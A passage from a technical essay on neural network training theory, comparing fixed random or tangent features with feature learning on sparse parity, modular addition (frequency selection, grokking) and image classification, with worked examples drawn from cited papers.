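Fixed features can also fail on tasks easier than parity. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) first consider a target that is a weighted sum of d inputs, with a weight vector of length 1. A network that can change its weights needs only one neuron to fit this target. But if the features are d/2 or fewer random weighted sums of the inputs, even the best combination of them almost always leaves a squared error of at least 1/4, because the random sums span at most half of the dimensions and a good part of the target lies outside them.

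Their main result concerns a single neuron that replaces negative sums with zero. To copy it with a squared error of 1/50 or less, r fixed features with output weights u₁ to uᵣ must satisfy

r × (largest |uᵢ|) ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴)

for some constant c. Either the number of features or their weights must therefore grow exponentially with d. One version of the theorem covers random networks of any depth, and another covers tangent features and kernels.

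In the proof, about 6d² such neurons add up to a wave along one direction. A wave in a random direction has almost no correlation with any function chosen beforehand, so fixed features cannot reproduce most waves. Since every wave is a sum of neurons, fixed features must also fail to reproduce some of the neurons.

The theorem concerns only very accurate approximations. The target's weights have length d³, so with d = 50 the sum inside the neuron has a standard deviation of 125,000, while the theorem allows a typical error of only 0.14. It doesn't rule out a rougher approximation with far fewer features. Still, gradient descent can learn a single neuron on such inputs, and the fixed-feature theory cannot explain how.

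In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) compare three ways of training on a quadratic function of d inputs, with unlimited examples. A quadratic function has d principal directions, some of which matter more than others. In their experiments d was 450, and they drew the strengths of the directions from an exponential distribution. For this case their formulas give the following errors, relative to always predicting the average:

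| Neurons | Only output weights trained | Tangent features | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 95% | 86% | 40% |
| 225 | 83% | 38% | 3% |
| 450 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 4,500 | 55% | 0% | 0% |

Full training turns the neurons towards the strongest directions, while the tangent features can fit the function only along the neurons' random starting directions. Once there are as many neurons as inputs, the random directions cover the whole space and the gap between full training and the tangent features closes. Extra width can replace feature learning in this example, but Ghorbani and colleagues expect the gap to persist in wider networks for cubic and higher-degree functions.

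### How the gradient picks out the relevant inputs

Any wrong guess at the three relevant inputs predicts the label no better than chance, so it is not obvious how gradient descent can find them. Barak and colleagues show that the first gradient already contains enough information to identify them.

In this example, a neuron has 50 weights, all equal to 1, and a constant of −7, so it is on when the inputs add up to 8 or more. The loss is −y × f(x), which is lower when the output f(x) has the same sign as the label y. Gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of y × xᵢ over the inputs that turn the neuron on.

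For the relevant input x₁, y × x₁ equals x₂x₃, because x₁² = 1. For the irrelevant input x₄, y × x₄ is the product of four inputs, x₁x₂x₃x₄. When the neuron is on, more inputs are +1 than −1, so any two of them agree slightly more often than not. This makes x₂x₃ positive on average, while a product of four inputs stays much closer to zero. The averages are 0.0050 for each relevant input and −0.0002 for each irrelevant one.

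(The constant matters here. Without it, the neuron switches on at a sum of zero, and for odd k the signal disappears by symmetry when d is odd.)

Each example contributes 0, +1 or −1 to the average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so it takes about 6,600 examples to bring the random error down to the size of the signal, 0.0050. With 32 examples per training step, the noise in one step is about 14 times the signal.

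But the signal points the same way at every step, so its effect on the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of the noise grows with the square root of that number. The two effects are equal after about 200 steps, and after 20,000 steps the signal's effect is ten times as large as the noise's. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays as it was at the start. In one network that Barak and colleagues measured, the difference between relevant and irrelevant inputs grew during training. They also suspect that the movement of the weights makes learning slower than expected when d is large.

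### Progress before the loss moves

The loss hardly changes during most of training. Barak and colleagues found that it fell noticeably only once the weights on the relevant inputs exceeded all the others.

They prove that this happens in a simplified network, which splits the inputs into k blocks with one relevant input in each, computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the k sums together. Suppose k = 3, and all weights start at 1. The weight w on each relevant input grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights, so

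change in w per unit of time = w², and therefore w = 1/(1 − t)

The irrelevant weights stay at 1. In a block of 10,000 inputs, the irrelevant ones add up to about 100 in size, so w has to reach roughly 100 before the relevant input stands out. It gets there at t = 0.99. The network's answers are nearly random for the first 99% of training, although w grows throughout, as the weights in the diagonal network did before each jump.

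### Why this isn't a lucky search

A flat loss followed by sudden success could also come from a random search. Training might shake the weights about until they happen to land on the right rule. Barak and colleagues tested many kinds of networks on problems with up to 30 inputs and k between 2 and 4, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least 20% of runs succeeded with a suitable learning rate, within 100,000 steps. They give several reasons to reject the random-search explanation:

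- **Training time depends on k.** The starting weights don't favour rules with few inputs, and the chance that they lie close to a correct solution falls exponentially with d. A random search over weights would take exponentially long, but the observed times grew roughly as a power of d that depends on k.
- **No run finished early.** A search that guesses one of 19,600 rules at random at each step would finish within the first 196 guesses about 1% of the time. In a million training runs, none succeeded near the start.
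- **The starting weights mattered more than the examples.** Runs from the same start took similar times, even when the examples differed.
- **Learning slowed down disproportionately for larger d.** An exhaustive random search would keep to the same power of d.

The experiments also covered widths from one neuron to three million. Training time stopped improving at large widths, and the main benefit of more neurons was that fewer runs took very long. This is evidence against each neuron searching separately, since a thousand times as many neurons would then finish about a thousand times as fast.

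I find the second reason and the width experiment the most convincing, because they are evidence against random guessing in general. The first reason is evidence only against a search over weights, since guessing among rules with k inputs would also take about dᵏ steps.

### When width buys luck

Edelman and colleagues found that luck matters more when the number of examples is limited. Barak and colleagues mostly used fresh examples at every step, so every neuron could accumulate signal until the signal outweighed the noise. A network that reuses the same small dataset cannot average the noise away, so only a neuron with an unusually strong signal can learn.

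Edelman and colleagues start each neuron with s of its weights at 1 and the rest at 0. A neuron is lucky if its s inputs include all the relevant ones. With d = 50 inputs, k = 3 of them relevant, and s = 10, the chance is 10 × 9 × 8 / (50 × 49 × 48), or about one in 163. For a lucky neuron, the number of examples needed to find the relevant inputs grows as sᵏ⁻¹ instead of dᵏ⁻¹. Leaving out constants, that is 100 examples here instead of 2,500. A smaller s therefore makes lucky neurons rarer but lets them learn from fewer examples. A wide enough network will still contain some.

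They tested this in about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples, even though they had more capacity to memorize the data. They attribute this to luck, since a wider network is more likely to include neurons whose random starting weights suit the task. The pattern also held with ordinary starting weights, although starting each neuron with only two nonzero weights worked best. On 16 real classification tasks with tabular data, wide networks with such sparse starting weights usually did better too, and sometimes beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for this kind of data.

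A lucky neuron still has to learn through its gradient which of its s inputs matter, because it doesn't compute the rule at the start. These results therefore don't imply that training works by random search. The neuron is a lottery ticket in the original sense rather than a strong lottery ticket, which would compute the rule without training.

### What feature learning saves

Edelman and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for any network trained by gradient descent with worst-case errors in its gradients. Leaving out logarithmic factors, some rule will be out of reach unless

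(weights × steps × examples) / (chance of success) > ½ × (number of candidate rules)

For d = 50 and k = 3, an even chance of success requires a product of at least 4,900. A network with 520 weights, trained for 100 steps on 100 examples, exceeds this a thousandfold, but exceeding it doesn't guarantee success. The bound matters more as d and k grow, because it implies that a network can use less of one resource only by using more of another.

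The table shows how the requirements grow with d when k is fixed. The last two rows come from a theorem by Edelman and colleagues that applies to even k.

| Method | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test every rule | None, but dᵏ tests | log d |
| Fixed kernel | Any number | dᵏ |
| Full training, each neuron starts with a fixed fraction of the inputs | Independent of d | dᵏ⁺¹ |
| Full training, each neuron starts with a fixed number of inputs | dᵏ | d² log d |

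Feature learning therefore doesn't automatically save examples. In the third row it saves neurons. In the last row it saves examples, which no fixed kernel can do, but the network needs as many neurons as there are candidate rules, up to a constant. Each training step then takes on the order of dᵏ⁺³ log d operations, more than testing every rule directly. (Testing every rule has the advantage that the programmer already knows the answer is a product of k inputs.)

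Other tasks can be easier. In a continuous version of the problem, the inputs follow a bell curve and the label depends on one hidden direction. A random neuron in 50 dimensions overlaps with this direction by about 1/√50, or 0.14, so it starts with a partial match, which is impossible with parity. The signal grows with the overlap, in proportion to its (k − 1)th power, where k is now the lowest degree at which the label correlates with the hidden direction.

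Edelman and colleagues summarize the theory of such tasks up to 2023. Ben Arous and colleagues (2021) showed that ordinary gradient descent needs about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, and Damian and colleagues (2023) reduced this to about dᵏ⁄² by smoothing the loss. With d = 50 and k = 4, smoothing reduces the number from 125,000 to 2,500, ignoring constants. The number of examples needed to find a hidden feature therefore depends partly on the training method, not only on what the random weights contain.

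### The three questions

Whether the feature exists before training depends on the neurons' starting weights. With ordinary starting weights, every neuron responds to all 50 inputs, and the chance that a random network correlates noticeably with a sparse parity rule falls exponentially with the number of inputs, d. At the start there is only a small difference in the gradient, which comes from the labels as well as the weights.

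If each neuron starts with exactly three nonzero weights, a network with 100,000 neurons will almost certainly contain at least one that responds only to the relevant inputs. Edelman and colleagues believe that the network could learn to select such neurons from few examples, but they haven't proved it. A lazy network with the same neurons would still need on the order of 19,600 examples, because it would spread its weight changes over all the neurons. Learning from far fewer examples would require something like the sparse solution of the diagonal network, which concentrates on a few features.

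Training changes the neurons themselves, but we can also describe the change as selection among the inputs, because each neuron starts with weight on many inputs and ends with most of it on three. Barak and colleagues call this amplification. The trained network computes a product of three inputs, which no neuron computed before and which the tangent features of a small network could barely approximate. Selecting inputs has therefore built a feature, as selecting weights does when we apply a mask to a random network.

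In the simplified network of Barak and colleagues, each relevant weight speeds up the growth of the others, while the irrelevant weights don't change. The inputs are independent, so no irrelevant input can substitute for a relevant one.

Barak and colleagues found that networks trained on small datasets often memorized the training examples first and learned the rule much later. This delayed learning worked best with moderate weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Merrill and colleagues (2023) study the delay as a possible competition between two parts of the network, a dense subnetwork and a sparse one.

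## Learning modular addition

Before training on the parity task, a network with ordinary random weights contains nothing close to the rule. In modular addition, by contrast, the candidate features are a handful of waves, and in a sense every random neuron contains all of them. We can therefore track how these waves compete within a single neuron and check how much its random initial weights determined the outcome.

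Modular addition is addition on a clock. If the clock has 23 hours, 15 + 12 = 4, because the count starts again after 23 steps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on this task. The network receives two numbers x and y from 0 to 22 and gives a score to each of the 23 answers. Each neuron has one input weight for each of the 23 numbers and one output weight for each answer. It adds its input weights for x and y, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by its output weight for answer j. The network sums these products over all neurons to get the score of answer j.

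### The solution that training finds

At the start, a neuron's 23 input weights are random. After training on all 529 pairs, they follow a wave when plotted against the numbers 0 to 22, and so do its output weights:

input weight for number j = α cos(2πkj/23 + φ)

output weight for answer j = β cos(2πkj/23 + ψ)

The *frequency* k is the number of complete waves that fit into 23 steps, from 1 to 11. The *magnitudes* α and β are the heights of the waves, and the *phases* φ and ψ are their starting points. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency and with an output phase equal to twice its input phase. Earlier researchers had found both patterns, and He and colleagues explain how the neurons work together.

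A wave suits this task because it repeats after 23 steps, as the clock does, so adding numbers on the clock amounts to adding angles. The mathematics is simplest for neurons that square their sums. The trained network keeps its perfect accuracy if squaring replaces its own function, so the simplification does little harm. Such a neuron adds to the score of answer j an amount proportional to

cos²(πk(x − y)/23) × [cos(2πk(x + y − j)/23) + two terms that depend on φ]

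The cosine in the brackets is largest when j is the right answer. The two terms that depend on φ favour wrong answers, but they cancel if the neurons at each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues prove that the total over all 11 frequencies is then proportional to

−1 + 11.5 (if j = x + y) + 5.75 (if j = 2x) + 5.75 (if j = 2y)

with all sums taken on the clock. For 3 + 5, the answer 8 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 10 score 4.75 each, and the other 20 answers score −1. The false peaks at 6 and 10 come from the squared cosine. It doesn't depend on φ, so spreading the phases can't remove it.

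The network needs neurons with varied frequencies and phases. He and colleagues constructed networks of 128 neurons with fixed magnitudes and measured the loss. It was about 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11 frequencies, 0.03 with four and 1.64 with one. When they kept all 11 frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer the same score.

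### A race inside each neuron

Any list of 23 numbers equals a constant plus 11 waves, one for each frequency. A random neuron therefore starts with all 11 frequencies, each with random magnitudes and phases, and after training it has only one frequency.

He and colleagues analyse how this happens in a simplified setting, with neurons that square their sums, very small starting weights, training on all pairs and very small steps. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same score, so its error hardly depends on what any neuron has learned. The neurons then train independently of one another, and so do the frequencies within each neuron. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the *mismatch* between the phases at one frequency, and p = 23. Per unit of time,

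change in α = 2p αβ cos D

change in β = p α² cos D

change in D = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

The magnitudes grow fastest when the mismatch D is zero and shrink when it is more than 90°. D always moves towards zero, and moves faster when the magnitudes are larger, so alignment and growth reinforce each other. If the two magnitudes start equal, a mismatch of 60° falls below 4° by the time β has doubled.

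Growth also accelerates more sharply here than in the diagonal network. There, a weight grew by a steady percentage as long as the error stayed the same. Here the percentage rises with β, so small differences between frequencies become large. If two frequencies start with equal magnitudes but mismatches of 20° and 60°, solving the equations shows that when the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about tenfold.

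He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which the frequency with the largest starting magnitudes and the smallest mismatch wins. Their theorem covers only the case where all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, and shows that the one with the smallest mismatch wins. Their evidence for the role of magnitude comes from simulations.

In many neurons, no single frequency has both the largest starting magnitudes and the smallest phase mismatch. According to the equations, doubling a frequency's starting magnitudes halves the time it needs to grow by a given factor. A frequency with a mismatch of 60° can therefore outgrow one with a mismatch of 20° if its magnitudes start about 8% larger. Random weights usually differ by more than that. If a layer's weights are drawn from a normal distribution, one of any two frequencies starts at least twice as strong as the other about 40% of the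 time. Among frequencies with mismatches below 90°, starting magnitude, which the theorem leaves out, therefore probably determines which frequency wins more often than phase does.

| Claim | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it, and its phases align | Proof | Squaring neurons, tiny weights, early training |
| From equal magnitudes, the smallest mismatch wins | Proof, with high probability | The same |
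| Larger starting magnitudes also help | Simulation | Small random weights |
| Each neuron ends with one frequency, and the network covers all 11 | Experiment | 512 neurons that replace negative sums with zero |

The neurons in the proofs square their sums, while those in the main experiment replace negative sums with zero. He et al. report that squaring often makes training unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases outgrow the rest. Neurons that replace negative sums with zero train reliably, but their frequencies are not fully independent. For example, a neuron at frequency 1 also develops small weights at frequencies such as 3 and 5.

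### What is selected and what is built

Training selects each neuron's frequency from 11 candidates that are all present before training. The neuron's starting weights largely determine which one comes to dominate.

The presence of every frequency at the start is weak evidence of selection by itself, because any list of 23 numbers can be written as a sum of waves. It can also be written as a sum of 23 spikes, each with a single nonzero entry, so we could equally say that training selected among spikes. Waves are the better unit because each frequency develops on its own early in training, whereas the change in a single input weight depends on the neuron's other weights. The selection claim also makes a prediction that could have failed, which is that the starting magnitudes and phases alone are enough to identify the likely winner.

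This selection explains which neuron learns which frequency, but little about what the network computes. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, about 47 neurons learn each frequency on average. If each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the frequencies, the chance that no neuron learns a given one is less than one in a billion billion. Different random starting values would change which neurons learn which frequencies, but the network would add just as well. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets needed their original starting values, but in this wide network the starting values of any single neuron don't matter much.

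Training builds the phase alignment. In the random network, a neuron's output phase is unrelated to its input phase, and training changes both until one is twice the other. Without this relation, the neuron's contribution would not peak at the right answer.

The balance across neurons comes partly from the random initialization and partly from training. For a simplified model with infinitely many neurons, He and colleagues prove that phases that start evenly spread are still evenly spread after alignment. The neurons don't need to coordinate for this, because many independent random phases cover the circle. Equal magnitudes can't come from the initialization alone, since some neurons align sooner and grow earlier, so training has to even them out. In the 512-neuron network, the final magnitudes were nearly identical.

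During this stage, the growth of one frequency does not slow the others, because each frequency's equations do not contain the rest. One frequency comes to dominate only because it grows faster.

### When the data favour some frequencies

He and colleagues gave each number its own input, which treats all frequencies alike, so the random weights determine which ones the network learns. Kunin and colleagues analyse modular addition with inputs that favour some frequencies, using a method they call alternating gradient flows.

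Training repeats the same process as in the diagonal network. The first inactive, or *dormant*, neuron whose score reaches a threshold becomes active, and the active neurons then reduce the loss together. A dormant neuron's score builds up from its *utility*, the average over the examples of its output times the remaining error. A tiny neuron changes direction much faster than it changes size. At size 0.01, it turns about 100 times as fast as it grows, so it usually points in a direction with high utility before its output is large enough to matter.

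In the example by Kunin and colleagues, the clock has 20 hours. A fixed pattern of 20 values stands for zero, and the same pattern shifted by a places stands for the number a. The network has to produce the pattern shifted by the sum. The pattern consists of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The utility of a dormant neuron is proportional to

Σ (strength)³ × (product of the neuron's magnitudes) × cos(mismatch)

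summed over the frequencies. A neuron has three magnitudes at each frequency, because it has separate weights for each of the two inputs and for the output. A wave of half the strength therefore offers an eighth of the utility, and a wave of a quarter of the strength offers a sixty-fourth.

The method predicts that the network learns frequency 1, then 3, then 5. Once the active neurons have fitted frequency 1, the remaining error no longer contains it, so the dormant neurons learn frequency 3 next. The predicted loss plateaus at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero. A network of 18 neurons trained by gradient descent followed the predicted order closely.

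The match is good, but Kunin and colleagues' proof covers only the diagonal network. For modular addition, they assume that whole groups of neurons become active together.

They also state that the utility's only local peak is at the strongest frequency, and that nearly every neuron therefore ends up there. Their formula seems to allow other peaks. Suppose a neuron has all its weight on frequency 3 and shifts a small share ε to frequency 1. The utility from frequency 3 falls in proportion to ε², while the utility from frequency 1 rises only in proportion to ε³, because it is a product of three magnitudes. For small ε the loss is larger than the gain, so the neuron would stay at frequency 3. With aligned phases, a neuron ends up at frequency 3 if it starts with more than eight times as much of frequency 3 as of frequency 1, since the cubed strengths differ by a factor of eight.

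The two accounts are connected because a frequency's chance of winning a neuron depends on the cube of its strength in the data, multiplied by its random head start. If one frequency is twice as strong as another in the data, the weaker one rarely has enough of a head start to win. When each number has a separate input, all the strengths are equal, so the winner depends only on the head start, as it did between equally good inputs in the diagonal network.

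Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the prediction to tasks in which the order of the inputs matters, such as combining the rotations and reflections of a triangle. In these tasks, the simplest components of the operation play the role of frequencies. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained from vanishingly small weights, learns these components one at a time, and that the encoding of the inputs determines the order.

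### Late generalization

When researchers hold some of the pairs out of training, networks often show the same delay as on small parity datasets, memorizing first and generalizing much later. Researchers call this *grokking*. He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs, about 397 of the 529, with a strong weight decay of 2.0. Training went through three stages:

- **Memorization.** In the first 1,000 steps the network learned the pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. By about step 2,200 it had fitted those as well. Accuracy on the held-out pairs was about 70%, but only because this network treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identically, and about 72% of the held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set. On the rest, accuracy was zero.
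- **Fast generalization.** Until about step 10,000, the loss kept pushing the weights up while weight decay shrank the weaker frequencies in each neuron. The loss on held-out pairs fell sharply.
- **Slow clean-up.** With almost no training loss left, weight decay dominated. The weights shrank, and accuracy on the held-out pairs crept up to 100%.

One explanation of grokking, proposed in 2023 by Kumar and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, is that the network moves from the lazy to the feature-learning regime. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the process as follows: the network first fits the training pairs by combining nearly fixed random features. At this point the data give the hidden weights no clear direction, because the signal reaching them is mostly noise. Later the signal lines up with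 the task, the hidden weights change substantially, and the network finds a solution that generalizes.

When each number has its own input, a lazy network can memorize the training pairs, but it learns nothing from them about how to add a new pair. This is because the tangent kernel of a very wide network then depends only on how many numbers two pairs have in common, as it did for words in the analogy test. If neither 3 + 5 nor 5 + 3 was in the training set, the network's score for each answer, leaving out its random starting output, is a term that depends on 3 plus a term that depends on 5. Scores of this form can't express modular addition, because averaged over all pairs, the right answer gets exactly the same score as the average answer.

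The run by He and colleagues fits the lazy-to-rich account only in part. By the end of memorization, one frequency had begun to dominate in each neuron, with noise at the others, and the phases were roughly aligned. The hidden weights had therefore left their random values well before the network could generalize. Most of the delay came from removing the weaker frequencies. A network with larger starting weights would probably stay lazy for longer, so the account may fit such networks better.

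Early in training, some frequencies outgrow others without making them shrink. During the clean-up, the weaker frequencies do shrink. Weight decay is then acting on a network that already fits its training pairs, and a frequency that contributes little to the fit has nothing to offset the decay.

### Selection between basins of the loss

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as another kind of selection. Many settings of the weights fit the training pairs, and they form separate regions, or *basins*, in which the loss is close to zero. The network first reaches a basin where it memorizes the training pairs and later moves to one where it generalizes.

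Basins can be compared by their *local learning coefficient* λ. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the basin's minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so when λ is small, many nearby settings do almost equally well. In an ordinary bowl-shaped basin, λ is half the number of weights. It is lower when some changes to the weights leave the output the same.

In Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it with the data, the total probability of a basin after n examples is about

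e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ)

if we ignore slowly varying factors. Between two basins that fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ wins. With 400 examples and a difference of 5 in λ, it is about 10¹³ times as probable.

Cullen and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 53, training a network of 1,024 neurons from 100 random initializations. Their estimate of λ, which uses only the training data, rose and then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed. Accuracy on the training pairs stayed the same throughout.

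The case for the ranking of the basins rests on the measured curves, because the formulas from Cullen and colleagues give it weaker support. For a network of that size, the formula for the memorizing solution puts λ between about 2,800 and 27,000, while the one for the generalizing solution gives about 81,000. Taken at face value, these figures would make the memorizing basin more probable. However, the formulas aren't directly comparable, because the one for memorization treats the hidden weights as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also describe their value for the generalizing solution as a reference point that trained networks may fall below. To get under 27,000, the network would have to behave as if only about a third of its neurons were distinct.

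In the Bayesian account, this is selection in Levins and Lewontin's sense. Every setting of the weights has some probability from the start, and the data shift probability from one basin to another without changing any of the settings. But a training run has only one setting of the weights at a time, so before training the network could express the generalizing solution but did not contain it. Cullen and colleagues note that their theory predicts which basin is preferred, not how gradient descent reaches it. In the run by He and colleagues, the network reached it by enlarging one wave in each neuron and shrinking the other ten.

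## Image classifiers compared with their own frozen-feature versions

For modular addition, researchers know what the right features look like and can watch them form. Nobody has a list of the right features for photographs, so researchers compare an image classifier with a version of itself whose features cannot change. If both do equally well, reweighting fixed features is enough to explain the result. If the ordinary network does better, part of its performance probably comes from features that training changed.

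### Three ways to measure the regime

The most direct test is to train the network's first-order expansion around its random starting weights and compare the expansion's accuracy with that of ordinary training. This means computing the tangent features at those weights, holding them fixed and training only their coefficients. An infinitely wide network doesn't need to be trained, because the exact solution gives its predictions.

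Researchers can also measure how far the tangent kernel moves. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, treat the table of kernel values for a set of images as one long list of numbers and compare two such lists:

distance = 1 − (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of one list × length of the other)

Suppose two images each have K = 1 with themselves and K = 0.8 with each other. If training changes the 0.8 to −0.8, the distance is 0.78. If training doubles every entry, the distance is 0, because doubling the kernel has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. By this measure, the diagonal network with one input didn't change, although its kernel grew fifty-fold.

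The distance shows that the features changed, but not whether the change was useful. To find out, Fort and colleagues train the network normally for some time, compute a new first-order expansion at its current weights, and train only that expansion from then on. If the expansion ends up as accurate as the fully trained network, the features at that point were already good enough, and the rest of training could have just reweighted them.

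### Finite networks against infinite ones

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. One was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two were convolutional, so they applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each had eight layers with 512 channels per layer, where a channel is one feature computed at all positions. One convolutional network passed every activation to the output layer, and the other first averaged each channel over the whole image (*pooling*). Lee and colleagues used squared loss and a small learning rate to stay close to the theory. The ranges in the table cover two ways of scaling the weights.

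| Network | One finite network | Average of 64 finite networks | Infinite width, tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57–61% | 67–71% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80–81% | 84–85% | 77% |

Frozen features beat a single finite network in two of the three cases. For the fully connected network, averaging the predictions of 64 networks removes the whole deficit, because it removes the noise from each network's random starting outputs. An average of 64 first-order expansions also scored 58%, so the fully connected networks seem to have been close to lazy with these settings. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned features would help.

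The results depend heavily on the training settings. Adding weight decay and stopping training early, both ordinary practices, raised one of the convolutional networks without pooling from 61% to 76%, well above its kernel. Weight decay moves a network away from the lazy regime. The fully connected network never matched its kernel without averaging, and its best result with such techniques was about 55%.

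The most direct test can mislead for the pooled network. The network's first-order expansion classified only about 70% of new images correctly, 10 points below the ordinary network, whereas the infinite kernel was only 3 or 4 points below. Even after more than 10 million steps, the expansion had not finished learning and classified less than 90% of its training images correctly. As with the handwritten digits, a lazy network learns each pattern at its own rate, and pooling widens the spread between the fastest and slowest rates by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels in an image. Much of the 10-point gap therefore comes from slow training.

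In the infinite-width limit, applying the same weights everywhere in a convolutional network without pooling has no effect on its outputs, so a lazy network of this kind can't benefit from it. Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting the test images. A wide convolutional network's accuracy fell as fast as a fully connected network's, while the accuracy of a narrower convolutional network trained with weight decay fell much more slowly. The convolutional networks made use of their built-in structure only outside the lazy regime.

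Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that wide networks stay lazy on cross-entropy if training includes a penalty on the weights, or if the targets are not all-or-nothing. Without either condition, the outputs can grow without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 100%, which it never quite reaches. Researchers had thought this growth ruled out lazy training at any width.

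### The gap grows with more data

A comparison at one size of training set can favour either side. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the error falls as the number of examples n grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic photographs, and gave the network and its kernels the same loss and optimizer. In each case the error fell roughly as 1/n^β:

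| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| The network's own tangent kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times |

The last column follows from the exponents, so a difference of a few percentage points at one size can become a large difference at another. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the kernel of a Wide ResNet performed about as well as the network up to about 10,000 training images.

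The result held, with β above 0.26, when Vyas and colleagues made the network four times narrower or 16 times wider, and when they reduced the learning rate tenfold. With the number of examples fixed, widening the networks at first reduced their error, but much greater widths raised it towards that of the infinite kernel. So the networks learned useful features because they were far from the lazy limit, and widening a network under this scaling gradually removes those features. This need not happen under other scalings. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found that feature-learning networks of different realistic widths behaved alike on the same kind of synthetic photographs, although the differences grew on ImageNet and in language modelling.

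The 2022 experiments also show that the changed features account for the network's advantage. Vyas and colleagues took the tangent kernel of a fully trained network, fitted it from scratch to the same examples and got about the same error as the network. But the features have to keep changing as the training set grows. When the researchers took the kernel from a network trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images and gave only the kernel more data, β fell to about 0.10, lower than for the kernel of the random network. A network learns better features from 64,000 images than from 16,000, and reweighting either set of features works less well than learning new ones.

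### When do the features form?

Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and tracked how its kernel changed. The kernel changed very fast for two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, constant rate. This happened even with a fixed learning rate, so the usual reductions in learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

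They also tested when the outcome of training is settled. They trained a network for a while, then made two copies and trained each on the examples in a different order. Copies made before any training ended in different basins of the loss, separated by weight settings with high error. Copies made after two to five epochs ended in the same basin. The effect of example order at the start is hard to reconcile with the idea that the initial random weights determine the result. These results also fit the finding that lottery tickets in larger image networks only work when trained from weights saved early in training.

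Restarting the first-order expansion gave the clearest evidence on timing. An expansion taken after three or four epochs made at most a third as many errors as one taken at the start. To match the network trained for the full 200 epochs, the expansion had to be taken somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90, or 15% to 45% of the way through training.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the learning rate. Fort and colleagues compared the expansion with ordinary training continued at a very low learning rate. Ordinary training did better only when they switched to the expansion or the low rate during the first few epochs. After that, the two did equally well. The expansion therefore describes small steps from about epoch 5, but not the large steps used in normal training.

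These results suggest that training has two stages. The network builds its features early, which fits a developmental explanation, and afterwards mostly reweights them.

Vyas and colleagues dispute the boundary between the stages. They extracted the kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to all the training data and plotted its error against time on log-log axes. During the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the kernel hardly changed and the network behaved lazily. After that, the points fell on a nearly straight line, with no slowdown in improvement.

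The two findings are compatible, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the kernel's error falls in proportion to 1/t^0.3, where t is the number of epochs. Between epochs 1 and 2 it falls by 19%, and between epochs 10 and 11 by 3%. On an ordinary plot this looks like a fast stage followed by a slow one, but the same rule holds throughout. The periods also fit together. Vyas and colleagues followed training only until the network had almost fitted its training data, at epoch 32, and Fort and colleagues found that the expansion caught up at epoch 30 at the earliest. (The networks and tasks differ, so the agreement in epochs may be partly a coincidence.)

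The evidence supports only a weaker version of the two-stage account. Features improve fastest at the start and keep improving for much of training, and reweighting them is enough only after that. The evidence for a sudden change is stronger for the choice of basin than for feature quality.

The boundary is sharper in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), which tracks the kernel of networks that physicists use to estimate how a proton's momentum is shared among its parts. The kernel changes considerably at first and then settles, after which the loss falls smoothly, as expected in lazy training.

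### Which features training strengthens

The kernel measurements don't identify any particular feature. To study individual features, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these properties. Before and after training, they froze the network and trained a single linear layer to read each property from its activations.

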